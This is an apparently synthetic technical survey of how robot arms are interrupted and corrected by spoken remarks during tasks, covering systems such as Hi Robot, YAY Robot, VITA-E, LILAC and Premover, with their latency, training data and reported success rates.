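# Interrupting and correcting robots by voice during a task

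## How a robot is told what to do while it works

Voice correction means changing what a robot does by talking to it while it is acting. Most research on it concerns robot arms that handle everyday objects.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot clearing a table, with one bin for rubbish and another for dishes. When the arm picked up a bowl and started to carry it off, the person watching said "that's not trash", and the robot put the bowl back down.

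If someone tells a robot holding a bowl, "No, that doesn't go there," the remark leaves out almost everything the robot needs. It doesn't name the object, specify a movement, or indicate where the bowl should go instead. The robot has to work out that "that" means the bowl in its gripper, then turn the denial into an instruction its arm can carry out.

### From a sentence to a movement

A neural network called a policy controls the arm's movements. At each moment, it takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and outputs what the joints should do next. Engineers usually train a policy by imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning. People first perform the task by controlling the arms directly, which is called teleoperation, while a computer records. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment is close to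 what the person did.

A policy made this way has a default behavior. *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025), Physical Intelligence's account of its own table-clearing robot, describes one example. The company trained its movement model, π0, to clear the whole table, putting all trash in the garbage and all dishes in the bin, and the model does this when it gets no further guidance. A remark from the user has to override this default.

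The policy also predicts a short run of future movements, called an action chunk, and the arm works through the chunk before the next prediction. The output at time t is A_t = [a_t, a_t+1, …, a_t+H−1], where each a is one movement and H is the length of the chunk. When a person interrupts, the arm is therefore carrying out movements that the policy predicted before the person spoke.

The robot processes language with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. A VLM trained only on web data can often answer sensibly when shown a picture of the table and asked which object to pick up next. Engineers can train a VLM further on robot recordings so that it outputs movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as π0.

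VLAs accept text, but Shi and colleagues report that on their own they are mostly limited to atomic commands, meaning short instructions for one step, such as "pick up the cup". This is because the recordings used to train them have labels like "pick up one piece of lettuce", each covering one to three seconds of movement. A bystander's protest, such as "that's not trash", looks nothing like these labels.

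Hi Robot therefore splits the work between two policies. The high-level policy, a VLM, receives the camera images and the user's words and writes the next atomic command. The low-level policy, π0, turns that command and the images into an action chunk. In the bowl scene, the high-level policy might have been issuing a command like "put the bowl in the trash". After the remark, with the bowl visible in the gripper, it writes something like "put the bowl down". The low-level policy receives only the new command, not the remark.

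Putting the bowl down was one reasonable interpretation, but the user didn't say where it should go, and a bowl that isn't trash could also belong in the dish bin. Physical Intelligence describes the implied instruction only as placing the object somewhere other than the trash, which left the model to choose the location.

### What people ask for

An interjection is anything a person says during a task to change what the robot does. A correction is an interjection that conveys that the current or planned behaviour is wrong and how to change it, even if the "how" is only implied, as with the bowl. "I also want some Kitkat", said to a robot fetching groceries, is an interjection but not a correction, because nothing had gone wrong. Interjections fall roughly into six kinds, which differ in how much of the robot has to respond.

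| Request | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "stop" | The arm's movement, at once; no new command is necessary |
| Small movement | "move a bit to the left" | The low-level policy's output; the words can serve as the command |
| Different object | "no, towards the blue marker" | The object in the high-level policy's command |
| Constraint | "I'm allergic to pickles" | Every later command from the high-level policy |
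| New goal | "I also want some Kitkat" | The high-level policy's sequence of commands |
| Preference | "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" | How often, or in what manner, the high-level policy asks for a step |

In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), users said "stop" or "pardon" before giving a verbal correction to the system, YAY Robot. Neither the high-level nor the low-level policy has to interpret that word. "That's all, no more", said when a sandwich is half made, sounds similar but requires the high-level policy to drop the remaining ingredients, though the arm may well finish its current movement.

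The low-level policy handles small movements almost entirely by itself. "Move a bit to the left" is already an atomic command, so YAY Robot sends it directly to the low-level policy in place of whatever the high-level policy had chosen. This works only if somebody recorded and labelled such movements beforehand. To collect these examples, Shi and colleagues watched the robot fail, noted what they wished they could tell it, and recorded demonstrations of those adjustments.

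Either the low-level or the high-level policy may handle a request for a different object, depending on whether the request names the object. A low-level policy could act directly on "Towards the blue marker", a phrase from *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), if it were trained on such phrases. When a person says only "I don't like that one", the high-level policy has to find the rejected object in the image and choose another.

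If the user has a pickle allergy, the high-level policy must avoid writing the command "pick up the pickles" until the sandwich is finished. Some constraints, such as staying well clear of a glass, apply to the robot's path rather than the object it picks up. Choosing different objects can't satisfy these constraints, so the robot needs a low-level policy (or a planner) that accepts instructions about how to move. Preferences are less strict than constraints, since a robot that ignores a request for more M&M's still makes trail mix, though not the mix the user wanted.

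All of this assumes that the user is right. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), a study of text-based agents, observes that correction systems typically treat whatever the user says as useful supervision. It proposes treating a factual claim as a hypothesis until the agent's observations or a further check confirm or contradict it. "That's not trash" is such a claim. If the bowl is greasy paper, a robot that obeys leaves rubbish on the table.

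### Speaking compared with steering

A person can also redirect a robot arm by taking over through teleoperation or by pushing it. By pushing, the person can indicate which way the arm should move, how far and when. MIT News reported in 2025 on a method in which the user nudges the robot mid-task and the system chooses the valid movement it has learned that best matches the nudge.

The drawback of steering is that it demands a lot of the person. An arm can move in more ways than a joystick has axes, so users usually have to keep switching between modes, such as one for position and another for tilt. Cui and colleagues also describe imprecise control and a high mental load. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) add in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* that both joysticks and hand guidance typically require prior expertise and undivided attention. A person correcting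 the robot by voice uses a microphone instead, and one sentence can apply in many places. Sharma and colleagues used "go to the left of the bleach" in several scenes with no extra effort, whereas hand guidance would have had to be repeated in each. Speech can also tell the robot things that a push cannot, such as that someone has an allergy.

How much training a speaker needs is less clear. The people who corrected YAY Robot had no background in computer science or robotics research, which is encouraging. But the same group had collected the robot's demonstrations by teleoperation, so they had a good idea of what it could do, which a first-time user would not have.

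The drawback of speech is that it's imprecise, since a phrase like "a bit" doesn't specify a distance. One of YAY Robot's tasks was to put a tape holder into a ziploc bag with about two millimetres to spare, and a person guiding that by voice can only say "left", watch, and say it again. Directions can also be ambiguous. In the study by Cui and colleagues, some users meant "rotate" and "tilt" from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

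Spoken corrections can also come too late. When Shi and colleagues recorded corrections to YAY Robot, they also kept the two seconds before each interruption to allow for human reaction time. Hi Robot's labelled skills last one to three seconds, so if people react as slowly to that robot, a remark can easily arrive after the movement it was about has ended. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, called real-time interaction essential in joint tasks where time is short, and noted that most interactive systems still required tightly controlled behaviour from their users.

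### Four systems from 2017 to 2023

Before robots had a vision-language model (VLM) to interpret remarks, researchers fed the user's sentence into quite different parts of the robot's system. The part they chose determined how much the user had to do.

Broad, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, connected language corrections to a motion planner, a program that searches for a path meeting given conditions. Their system matched each sentence to one of a fixed set of corrections that the designers had written in advance, and the planner then looked for movements that satisfied that correction. The system could not act on a sentence outside the set. Cui and colleagues credit the method with accepting corrections during the motion and needing little data, but they call the hand-written set brittle and point out that the planner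 needed a complete model of how the surroundings behave.

Sharma and colleagues kept the planner and replaced the fixed set with a learned model. A planner of this kind gives every possible position a cost and looks for the cheapest path. The total is normally C_T + C_B, where C_T is the cost of being far from the goal and C_B covers collisions and joint limits. From the user's sentence and an image of the scene, the model generates a third cost map, C_L, and the planner minimises the new sum:

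C_T + C_B + C_L

The instruction "Stay away from the bottle" permanently adds a penalty for being near the bottle. When a sentence names an intermediate stop, the system instead switches C_T off until the arm is close to the stop, then switches it back on.

In simulated scenes, the planner failed 6.4% of the time even with the goal's exact coordinates, because it could get stuck where every small step looked worse than staying put. One sentence from a person resolved 81% of those failures, and a second raised that to 93%, which took overall success from 94% to 99%. These results depend on the planner having those coordinates. When the sentence alone had to specify where to go, success on the ordinary cases was 69% and varied a great deal with the wording. Simple directions such as "go left" and changes of speed always worked, while instructions to go "behind" an object worked 20% of the time.

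*Interactive Language* (2022) uses no planner. It uses large-scale imitation learning to train a single policy that turns the current instruction into movement and accepts a new instruction at any point, whereas many earlier robots had to finish each skill first. The resulting robot could address 87,000 behaviours specified in words. In one demonstration, a person using only speech spent five minutes guiding it as it pushed objects on a table into a desired shape. Guiding a robot through a task step by step like this is called verbal coaching. In the terms used above, the person served as the high level and the policy as the low level.

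Cui and colleagues left the person holding a joystick and let the sentence change what the joystick did. Their system, LILAC, computes the arm's movement as

a = B · z

Here z is the pair of numbers from the two joystick axes, a is the six-number change in the gripper's position and orientation, and B is a 6 × 2 matrix. A small network produces B from the user's latest utterance and, if the utterance depends on the state of the scene, from that state too. While the user is carrying a book to a shelf, pressing left might move the book towards the shelf. After the user says "tilt down a little bit", B changes, and pressing left tilts the gripper.

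Twelve people tried LILAC on tasks such as inserting a book into a shelf and opening a drawer. It did significantly better than both the same joystick scheme without corrections and a fully autonomous policy at grasping, moving the object into place and finishing the task. The comparison with the joystick scheme is the informative one, because the autonomous policy had only the same small dataset to learn from, built on 50 full demonstrations, and such policies usually need thousands. Some participants did most of the task in correction mode, one axis at a time, which is close to the tedious control that LILAC was meant to replace.

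LILAC needed a person in every episode, because when nobody is on the joystick, z in the equation is zero, so a is zero and the arm stays still. *Interactive Language* needed one throughout any long task, since nothing else supplied the next step, although one person could guide several robots at once. Shi and colleagues place the 2017 system in the same group, as a shared-control design that requires constant corrections. Only Sharma and colleagues' planner finished most of its work unaided and needed a sentence just for the rest. Somebody still has to notice the failure, which the experiment didn't test because the researchers had sorted the failed cases into a separate set before anyone offered a correction.

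YAY Robot and Hi Robot keep the learned low-level policy of *Interactive Language* but replace the human coach with a second learned policy. This lets the robot work through a long task on its own, and the person speaks only when something should change.

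## Getting a spoken remark to the robot in time

A robot's arm keeps moving while a person says "that's not trash" and the robot works out how to respond. By the time it responds, a bowl may already be in the bin. Each of the several stages between the microphone and the motors adds delay.

### From the microphone to the arm

The first delay is the time it takes to say the remark. Park, Jeong and Gong (2026) analysed about 26,000 voice commands from 593 people in *Premover* and found a median speed of 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word. At that speed, "stop" takes 0.4 seconds and "move a bit to the left" takes 2.4 seconds.

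Software then has to detect speech, often from loudness alone, and a speech recogniser turns the audio into text. The recogniser delivers words unevenly. In the recordings Park and colleagues made for their simulations, words came out late and in bursts.

The text then goes to the high-level policy or straight to the low-level policy, while the arm is still partway through an action chunk. The humanoid robot in *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) predicts 16 movements at a time, and its training recordings ran at 20 movements a second, so a full chunk covers about 0.8 seconds. Finishing the chunk adds up to 0.8 seconds to the delay. The robot can avoid that wait by discarding the chunk, but it then immediately needs a command to hold still or a new chunk.

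The high-level policy doesn't run continuously, so designers also have to decide what triggers it. In YAY Robot, Shi and colleagues ran it every four seconds, the average length of a skill. A correction given after "stop" bypasses that policy, so it doesn't have to wait for the timer. But if nobody speaks and the robot drops a sponge just after the high-level policy has run, almost four seconds can pass before that policy processes the scene again.

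In Hi Robot, Shi and colleagues rerun the high-level policy after one second, or as soon as something the user says has been transcribed, because the policy reads speech as text. The user doesn't have to say "stop" first, which makes the exchange more natural, but the arm keeps following the old command until the new one arrives. YAY Robot does require the extra word, but saying it stops the arm, so the person can take as long as they like over the correction.

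In Shi and colleagues' design for Hi Robot, a spoken remark triggers a new command straight away, although the arm may still have to finish part of a chunk of actions. Liu and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they say Hi Robot can take up a new instruction only after completing the current atomic step.

### A second model that listens

Liu and colleagues built VITA-E so that a robot could take in speech even while moving or talking. VITA-E runs two copies of the same VLA in parallel. The active model drives the arm or speaks, while the standby model waits for the user's next remark.

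Each copy starts its output with a control token, a special symbol that the surrounding software acts on. One token marks a reply in words only. Another marks a reply that comes with a physical action, and a separator divides the spoken part from the instruction for the arm. If the user asks the robot to put a toy away, the model might produce the action token, the sentence "Okay, I will put the toy in the box", the separator, and "Pick up toy and place in box". The loudspeaker plays the sentence, and the part of the model that generates movements follows the instruction. Two other tokens mark a finished task and an immediate halt.

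When the user speaks while the arm is moving, the standby model processes the remark together with the camera image. If the remark is a question, the standby model answers aloud and the active model keeps moving the arm. If it is a new task, the standby model stops the active one and takes over. As a safety measure, the arm first returns to its starting pose by reversing its stored movements one by one. If the remark is "stop", the standby model produces the halt token, and the software ends the active model's movement loop and sends the robot a final halt command. The user can interrupt the robot's speech in a similar way.

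To teach the halt token, Liu and colleagues took recordings of ordinary tasks, inserted "Stop!" at random points and gave a halt as the correct output. In their test, the underlying VLM never responded correctly to an emergency stop before this training and always did afterwards.

In 30 trials of each kind of interruption on the humanoid, VITA-E succeeded at every speech interruption and emergency stop, and at 28 task switches (93.3%). In the two failures, the VLM misclassified the new command as conversation, so the robot replied instead of switching tasks. Thirty trials is a small number for testing an emergency stop, because one that failed 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30.

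Liu and colleagues report an average delay of 2.26 seconds, over ten tests, before the robot's spoken replies. They call the arm's stops instant but scored them only as success or failure. Switching tasks could easily take longer than 2.26 seconds because the arm first returns to its starting pose. If it retraces its path at the same speed, a user who changes their mind five seconds into a movement waits roughly another five before the new task begins. Liu and colleagues list smoother transitions as future work and acknowledge that running two models takes more computing power than running one.

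### How far the arm travels

These figures give a rough delay budget. Suppose a gripper moves at 10 cm per second.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices and reacts | 2 s, the allowance YAY Robot makes in its recordings | 20 cm |
| Saying "stop" | 0.4 s | 4 cm |
| Saying "move a bit to the left" | 2.4 s | 24 cm |
| Processing the remark | 2.26 s, VITA-E's delay before a spoken reply | 23 cm |
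| Finishing the current chunk | up to 0.8 s, from VITA-E's chunk length | up to 8 cm |

The rows come from different systems, and the 2.26 seconds is a proxy for an arm's response time. It may be too long, since VITA-E also had to generate speech. By these figures, "move a bit to the left" would take effect about 7.5 seconds after the mistake, by which time the gripper could have travelled 75 cm.

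Even the 23 cm that the robot moves during processing alone is too far for some remarks. A robot that is about to knock over a glass will have done so by then, so "stop" needs a faster route than other speech. YAY Robot and VITA-E both treat "stop" specially, and a physical stop button avoids the speech stages. The delay also affects requests for small movements, because "a bit to the left" refers to where the gripper was when the person spoke. These requests work much better if the arm has already stopped.

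When a user asks for a different object, the delay is acceptable if the arm is still on its way. If the gripper has already closed on the wrong object, the robot has to put it back, which usually wastes only a few seconds. The delay hardly affects new goals and preferences. "I also want some Kitkat" is just as useful two seconds later, and so is "I'm allergic to pickles", unless the robot is about to add pickles to the sandwich.

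When the robot can't undo an action, a correction has to come before it to help. When YAY Robot made trail mix, people told it to adjust the angle of the gripper or the position of the bag before it could pour nuts onto the table.

### Starting before the sentence ends

The robot can save some time by moving before the person has finished speaking. In Park and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot that waited for the whole spoken instruction spent 54.6% of the total time waiting. Their system, Premover, adds two small trained components to an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without changing the model itself.

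One component scores each patch of the camera image by how well it matches the words spoken so far. The other, called a readiness gate, estimates whether those words are enough for the arm to start moving. The arm starts when the gate's score passes a threshold twice in a row, with at least one new word in between. To train the gate, Park and colleagues used a language model to mark the word in each instruction at which the target first became clear.

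Sometimes the gripper has closed on an object before the person has said where to put it, as in "pick the tomato on top of the drawer and ...". Premover then predicts a separate action chunk for each place in the image that might be the destination. The arm carries out only the opening movements that all the chunks share, up to three, and then holds still until the next word arrives. If the chunks' first movements differ, the arm doesn't move.

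Park and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with synthesised speech. They ran 20 trials of each of five tasks, all of which involved moving one object.

| When the arm starts | Success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| After the full instruction | 81% | 60.5 s |
| Immediately | 66% | 65.5 s |
| When the target noun arrives | 55% | 76.8 s |
| When Premover's gate allows it | 86% | 49.7 s |

The saving of 10.8 seconds can't all come from moving while the person talks. At 150 words a minute, a person says 27 words in that time, far more than an instruction to put a block in a cup needs. The averages include failed attempts, so a method that fails less often will also tend to look faster. Park and colleagues suggest that the image scores may have improved the arm's movements too. In one set of simulations, where Premover and the waiting robot both succeeded about 98% of the time, the saving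 was only 0.7 seconds (8.17 to 7.49). That is probably closer to the time an early start saves by itself.

Starting immediately on half a sentence lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points and didn't save time, presumably because the arm had to recover from wrong starts. The problem was worse when the table held several identical objects and the words that told them apart came after the noun. On those tasks, the success rate was 35% for starting immediately, 57.5% for waiting and 71.7% for Premover.

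Premover is built for the opening instruction, not for corrections. Park and colleagues assume that the task stays fixed while the person is speaking, and they leave to future work cases where the person changes their mind after the arm has started moving. Corrections may be harder to act on early, since people often reverse themselves partway through, as in "put the cup in the, no, leave it". Halting early is less risky. A robot that halts at the first word of "stop when the bag is full" makes only a minor mistake.

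### Interrupting a robot that is talking

A robot that gives spoken replies may be in the middle of one when a person interrupts. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. To gauge how far each model had switched to listening, they measured how strongly its internal layers were predicting the user's next sounds. In a model called PersonaPlex, this signal rose almost as soon as the user began to talk if the model had been silent, but took about 0.6 seconds to recover if the user interrupted it mid-speech. They call this lag state inertia. At a normal speaking rate, the lag covers the user's first word and half of the second.

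To see whether the lag affected the answers, Chang and colleagues interrupted the models with questions that put the key word first, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 49% of these correctly when it had been silent, but only 28% when it had been talking. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations when the user began to speak pushed it towards its listening state and raised the score to 45% without retraining. Two other models also did worse when interrupted and better with the added vector.

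Corrections often put the most important word first. If a robot misses the first word of "don't pour it yet", it hears something close to the opposite instruction. VITA-E may avoid this problem because its standby model isn't speaking when the remark arrives. Its 30 speech-interruption trials don't confirm this, because they tested whether the robot stopped talking, not whether it caught the first word.

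A voice model can also detect an interruption and then fail to act on it. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) interrupted four commercial voice assistants with new information partway through their answers, in 200 conversations. To pass, an assistant had to meet every item on a checklist that reviewers had written for that conversation. Grok Voice Agent passed in 48.5% of conversations, GPT-realtime in 45%, Amazon Nova Sonic 2 in 26.5% and Gemini Live in 16.5%.

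Those pass rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the test included only conversations in which an automatic check had flagged a failure. In a comparison on 48 of the conversations, the four assistants together failed 92 times when interrupted and 55 times when the same information came after they had finished speaking, so interruption accounted for about 40% of the 92 failures.

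The failures that Modi and colleagues describe would be easy to recognise in a robot. Some assistants acknowledged the new information and then ignored it, for instance by recommending a caffeinated drink to a user who had just ruled out caffeine. A robot doing the same would say "okay" and carry on taking the bowl to the bin. Other assistants forgot an earlier condition after the interruption, as a robot might forget a pickle allergy when someone asks for extra cheese. Still others dealt with the interruption but dropped the original request, as a robot would if it added the cheese and left the sandwich unfinished.

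None of these assistants controlled a robot, so the rates may not apply to robots. But VITA-E's two failed task switches look similar, since the robot replied to the user without changing what it was doing. A spoken "okay" is therefore weak evidence that the correction has reached the arm.

### Misheard words and other people's conversations

Rooms with people in them are noisier than the conditions in most of these tests. Chang and colleagues detected the start of an interruption from the loudness of the signal, so a noise such as a dropped pan could also register as an interruption. They note that noisy rooms or several speakers may require a more robust method. Modi and colleagues left background noise and side conversations out of their benchmark.

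A robot may hear a clear remark that was meant for somebody else. A person could say "Leave it alone" to Hi Robot or to a child reaching for the same plate, and the words alone don't show which. A button or a wake word would show that the speaker is addressing the robot, but it would add a little time before each correction. YAY Robot's "stop" could serve the same purpose if the robot ignored any correction that didn't follow it, although the arm would still halt when a person said "stop" to somebody else.

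That false alarm delays the task by a few seconds, whereas a movement nobody asked for could break something. It therefore makes sense for a robot to halt on weak evidence and to need stronger evidence before it starts a new movement.

Transcription errors are most dangerous when nothing checks them. In YAY Robot, a wrong word goes straight to the low-level policy. A VLM that sees the table has some chance of catching the error. If the recogniser writes "ball" instead of "bowl" and there is no ball in view, the model can refuse. After extra training, VITA-E's VLM responded correctly to 90% of instructions that the robot couldn't carry out, up from 75%. Checking against the scene doesn't help when the recogniser confuses "can" with "pan" and both are on the table.

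In that case the robot can say what it is about to do. Hi Robot's high-level policy can add a spoken confirmation or a clarifying question to its command, which gives the user a chance to object. The objection then has to pass through every stage again, starting at the microphone. This delay is acceptable for getting an allergy right, but it is far too long when the user says "stop".

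## Letting the user's words override the planner: YAY Robot

In YAY Robot, a spoken correction replaces the high-level policy's command to the low-level policy, with no model interpreting it first. This is possible because the high-level policy outputs ordinary phrases, which a person can also supply.

### How the high-level policy picks a command

The high-level policy doesn't compose sentences. It picks from a list of the commands that people spoke while recording the training data. A text model called DistilBERT turns each command on the list into an embedding, a row of numbers that tends to be similar for phrases with similar meanings. From the camera images, the high-level policy produces an embedding of its own, e, and the system compares it with the embedding e_i of each command:

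s_i = cos(e, e_i)

The cosine similarity s_i is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. During training, a softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities:

P_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The learned temperature τ controls how much of the probability goes to the closest matches. Training raises the probability that the high-level policy gives to the command the person gave at that point in the recording. When the robot is running, the system picks the command with the highest similarity, so the high-level policy can't issue a command that nobody used during recording.

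To check whether the embeddings matter, Shi and colleagues replaced them with an arbitrary index number for each command. The robot did worse, and the high-level policy sometimes chose unreasonable commands. They suspect that the model relies on similarities between phrases. "Put the sponge in the bag" and "insert the sponge into the bag" have similar embeddings, so examples of one help the model learn the other, but arbitrary index numbers don't show that the two commands are related.

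A single image is sometimes not enough to choose the right command. When the scoop is near the food containers, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" can both be reasonable. The high-level policy therefore receives up to four images from each camera, spaced one second apart. Shi and colleagues also shifted the training targets slightly, so that towards the end of a step the policy tends to predict the next command instead of repeating the current one.

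### The override

Shi and colleagues write the rule for running the robot as two cases:

π_deploy(a_t | o_t−k:t) = π_L(a_t | o_t, l_user), if the user intervenes

π_deploy(a_t | o_t−k:t) = π_L(a_t | o_t, l_H), otherwise

Here π_deploy is the behaviour of the whole robot and π_L is the low-level policy. The movement a_t at time t consists of 14 target joint positions for the robot's two arms. The observation o_t contains the camera images and the current joint positions, and o_t−k:t is the run of observations from k steps earlier up to time t. The user's sentence is l_user, and l_H is the command with the highest probability under the high-level policy π_H, given the recent observations.

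The two cases differ only in the words that go into the low-level policy, π_L. The user isn't restricted to the list, because the system passes their sentence straight to π_L. An unrecorded wording can still work if its embedding is close to that of a recorded phrase.

The high-level policy takes only images as input, so it never receives l_user. When the override ends, it chooses the next command from the current camera images. This works after a correction like "move to the left", because the gripper is now in a better place and the task can continue from there, but it's a serious problem when the user states a constraint. In the trail mix task, one of the commands is "I want some peanuts", and nothing in the design would prevent the high-level policy from choosing it a few seconds after a user had mentioned a peanut allergy.

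### Teaching the low-level policy to follow corrections

For the override to work, Shi and colleagues needed recordings of both task steps and corrections, with every short segment labeled. Usually, people watch the video afterward and mark where each skill starts and ends, which is slow when a recording contains dozens of skills.

YAY Robot used live narration instead. The person teleoperating the robot says what they are about to do, such as "pick up the sponge", and then does it. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the audio, and software matches the text to the robot's movements.

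The operator has two foot pedals, one for instructions and one for corrections. For example, the operator might step on the instruction pedal, say "put the sponge into the bag" and miss the opening. They then step on the correction pedal, say "move a bit to the left" and fix the mistake. When Shi and colleagues prepare the training data, they delete the segment before the correction, because a policy that imitates everything in the recordings can learn to repeat the mistake. They keep the correction, which gives the low-level policy an example of how to recover from a bad position.

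There is little evidence that this filtering helps. Shi and colleagues tested it on a single policy without a high-level planner. The policy packed one item in five of 20 trials (25%) when trained on filtered data and in two of 20 (10%) when trained on all the data. At the other stages of bag packing and trail mix, the two versions differed by at most one trial, and at one stage the version trained on all the data did better. Shi and colleagues also report that training on all the data was less stable.

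People and robots make different mistakes, so an operator's own slips don't provide all the corrections a robot will need. This is why Shi and colleagues also ran partly trained policies and recorded the corrections that observers wished they could give. The resulting datasets differ a great deal in size:

| Task | Recordings | Length of each | Labelled segments | Different commands | Commands used at least three times |
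|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 1,170 | 40–100 s | 41,517 | 1,054 | 862 |
| Trail mix | 317 | 60 s | 7,008 | 104 | 47 |
| Plate cleaning | 265 | 24 s | 3,236 | 33 | 25 |

The bag-packing recordings total between 13 and 33 hours of movement for the task of putting three objects into a bag. The most common commands name steps of the task. Corrections, such as "wiggle" and "shake the bag a little", are more varied, and each one is rarer. In the trail mix data, more than half of the commands occur only once or twice, so the low-level policy has very few examples of each.

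The low-level policy is a modified version of Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), an imitation-learning method for precise manipulation. Shi and colleagues added layers that let the command's embedding change how the network processes the camera images.

### What live corrections achieved

Shi and colleagues tested the system on ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms and four cameras, using three tasks:

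- **Bag packing.** The robot puts a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. The third stage counts as a success only if the robot then lets go of the bag and nothing falls out.
- **Trail mix.** The robot picks up a bag and a metal scoop, then scoops three ingredients and pours them in.
- **Plate cleaning.** The robot picks up a plate and a sponge and wipes off 12 gummy bears, which stood in for stuck food.

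Each condition had 20 trials. In the live-correction condition, the operators, who had no robotics training, could speak to the robot but not touch it.

The paper's introduction describes a real-time improvement "from 15% to 50%". The two numbers match the smallest and largest gains in success rate across the stages, which were 15 percentage points in plate cleaning and 50 in bag packing. The phrase doesn't describe a rise in the success rate from 15% to 50%, because no stage of any task had a success rate of 15% without corrections, and the rate for packing all three items was 0%. The version that Shi and colleagues published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024 has the same wording and success rates as the March preprint.

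The table's success rates without corrections are the published figures. Shi and colleagues give the gain from live corrections as a range for each task (25–50 percentage points for bag packing, 30–45 for trail mix and 15–25 for plate cleaning), so the last column adds that range to the rate without corrections, capped at 100%.

| Stage | Single policy | YAY Robot without corrections | YAY Robot with live corrections |
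|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing, 1 item | 25% | 65% | 90–100% |
| Bag packing, 2 items | 0% | 20% | 45–70% |
| Bag packing, 3 items | 0% | 0% | 25–50% |
| Trail mix, 1 ingredient | 60% | 55% | 85–100% |
| Trail mix, 2 ingredients | 20% | 35% | 65–80% |
| Trail mix, 3 ingredients | 5% | 20% | 50–65% |
| Plate cleaning, plate and sponge picked up | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Plate cleaning, gummies removed | 55% | 60% | 85% |

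The plate-cleaning figures are exact. Picking up the plate and sponge started at 85% and could gain at most 15 points, so the 25-point gain must be for the gummies.

Many of the useful corrections were simple. When the gripper kept missing an object, "move to the left" was enough for the robot to grasp it. Spoken corrections also helped in situations the training data hardly covered, such as when the pen slid under the transparent bag or an object got caught in the bag's opening.

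The low-level policy could already make these movements before anyone spoke. The high-level policy's training data contained them, but it rarely commanded them and mostly issued the next step of the task. This is probably because each correction is rare in the data and the system always takes the most likely command. A person watching can see that the gripper is two centimetres off and ask for the adjustment. Shi and colleagues later fine-tuned the high-level policy on such remarks so that it would command the adjustments itself.

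This kind of test is a human-commander baseline, in which a person replaces or overrides the high-level policy to show what the low-level policy can do with good commands. Shi and colleagues treat the person as a nearly optimal high-level policy. This may slightly overestimate people, who react late and sometimes choose the wrong words. But a late correction usually still works, because these objects mostly stay where they are and the robot waits after "stop".

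If they are right, most of the remaining failures come from the low-level policy, which can't make the requested movements accurately enough. Even with a person correcting it, the robot failed to pack all three items in at least half of the trials. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from a better and more flexible low-level policy.

The success rates also don't show how often people had to speak. A robot that needs one sentence per bag is useful, but if it needs one every five seconds, the person is closer to coaching it through the task.

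### Alternatives to the learned high-level policy

The single policy in the table is ACT trained on the same recordings without a high-level policy. Splitting the work between two policies helped most with the first item in the bag, where YAY Robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the single policy in 5. YAY Robot also packed the second item in 4 trials, while the single policy never did, and it did better on the later ingredients in the trail mix. The single policy did slightly better on the first ingredient, and in plate cleaning YAY Robot was only five percentage points ahead. Neither packed all three items unaided, so the whole gain in packing all three came from the person.

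Shi and colleagues also replaced the learned high-level policy with a fixed script, using the best sequence of commands from earlier runs. Success fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the robot dropped the sponge, the script moved on to the next command anyway.

Their last alternative was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time. Every four seconds it received images from all four cameras and chose from a list of the 50 most useful commands, including adjustments such as "move to the left". It usually made two or three sensible choices before its choices stopped matching the scene. In one run it chose "put the sponge in the bag" while the sponge was still on the table. When the researchers pointed this out, it chose "lower the gripper", although the gripper was already touching the table. Phone photos taken from better angles didn't help.

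GPT-4V had suitable commands available, so it mainly struggled to judge what the images showed. Shi and colleagues concluded that VLMs without training on robot data weren't reliable enough to serve as the high-level policy. This was fair in early 2024, but it depended heavily on the model tested.

### The user has to know what to say

The main limit of YAY Robot's design is that the low-level policy must already be able to act on the user's sentence. "Rotate the gripper clockwise" works because people demonstrated it. "That's not trash" describes a mistake without naming a movement, and YAY Robot has no model to work out which movement is needed. It also has no step for rejecting a sentence. The low-level policy produces joint positions for any text it gets, so an unfamiliar remark could lead to almost any movement.

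The user therefore has to diagnose the problem, think of a movement that would fix it and phrase it roughly as the operators did. This is easier in bag packing, which has 1,054 commands, than in plate cleaning, which has 33. According to Shi and colleagues, RT-H, a system from the same year, is even more limited because it accepts only a fixed set of spatial movements. YAY Robot also can't use gestures, so pointing while saying "that one" doesn't help.

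Recording more demonstrations would widen the vocabulary, but every new kind of correction then costs more hours of teleoperation.

### More commands from the same recordings

It takes less work to write new labels for recordings that already exist. A robot that has learned to "wipe the table with the towel on the left" has also practiced grasping a towel and moving left, even though no label mentions either. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), Chen, Bhatia and colleagues used this idea to train VLAs, which they call Steerable Policies, on six kinds of command.

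| Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | put the carrot in the pot |
| Subtask | reach for the carrot |
| Movement phrase | move left |
| Gripper trace | move from (x1, y1) to (x2, y2) |
| Point | grasp the object at (x, y) |
| Combination | move left from (x, y) to the carrot |

The coordinates are pixels in the camera image. A trace gives the path the gripper should follow, while a point only marks where something is. Points are useful when the policy doesn't recognise an object's name. It may fail to pick up an unfamiliar toy by name but succeed when given a point, because the toy has a similar shape to things it has grasped before.

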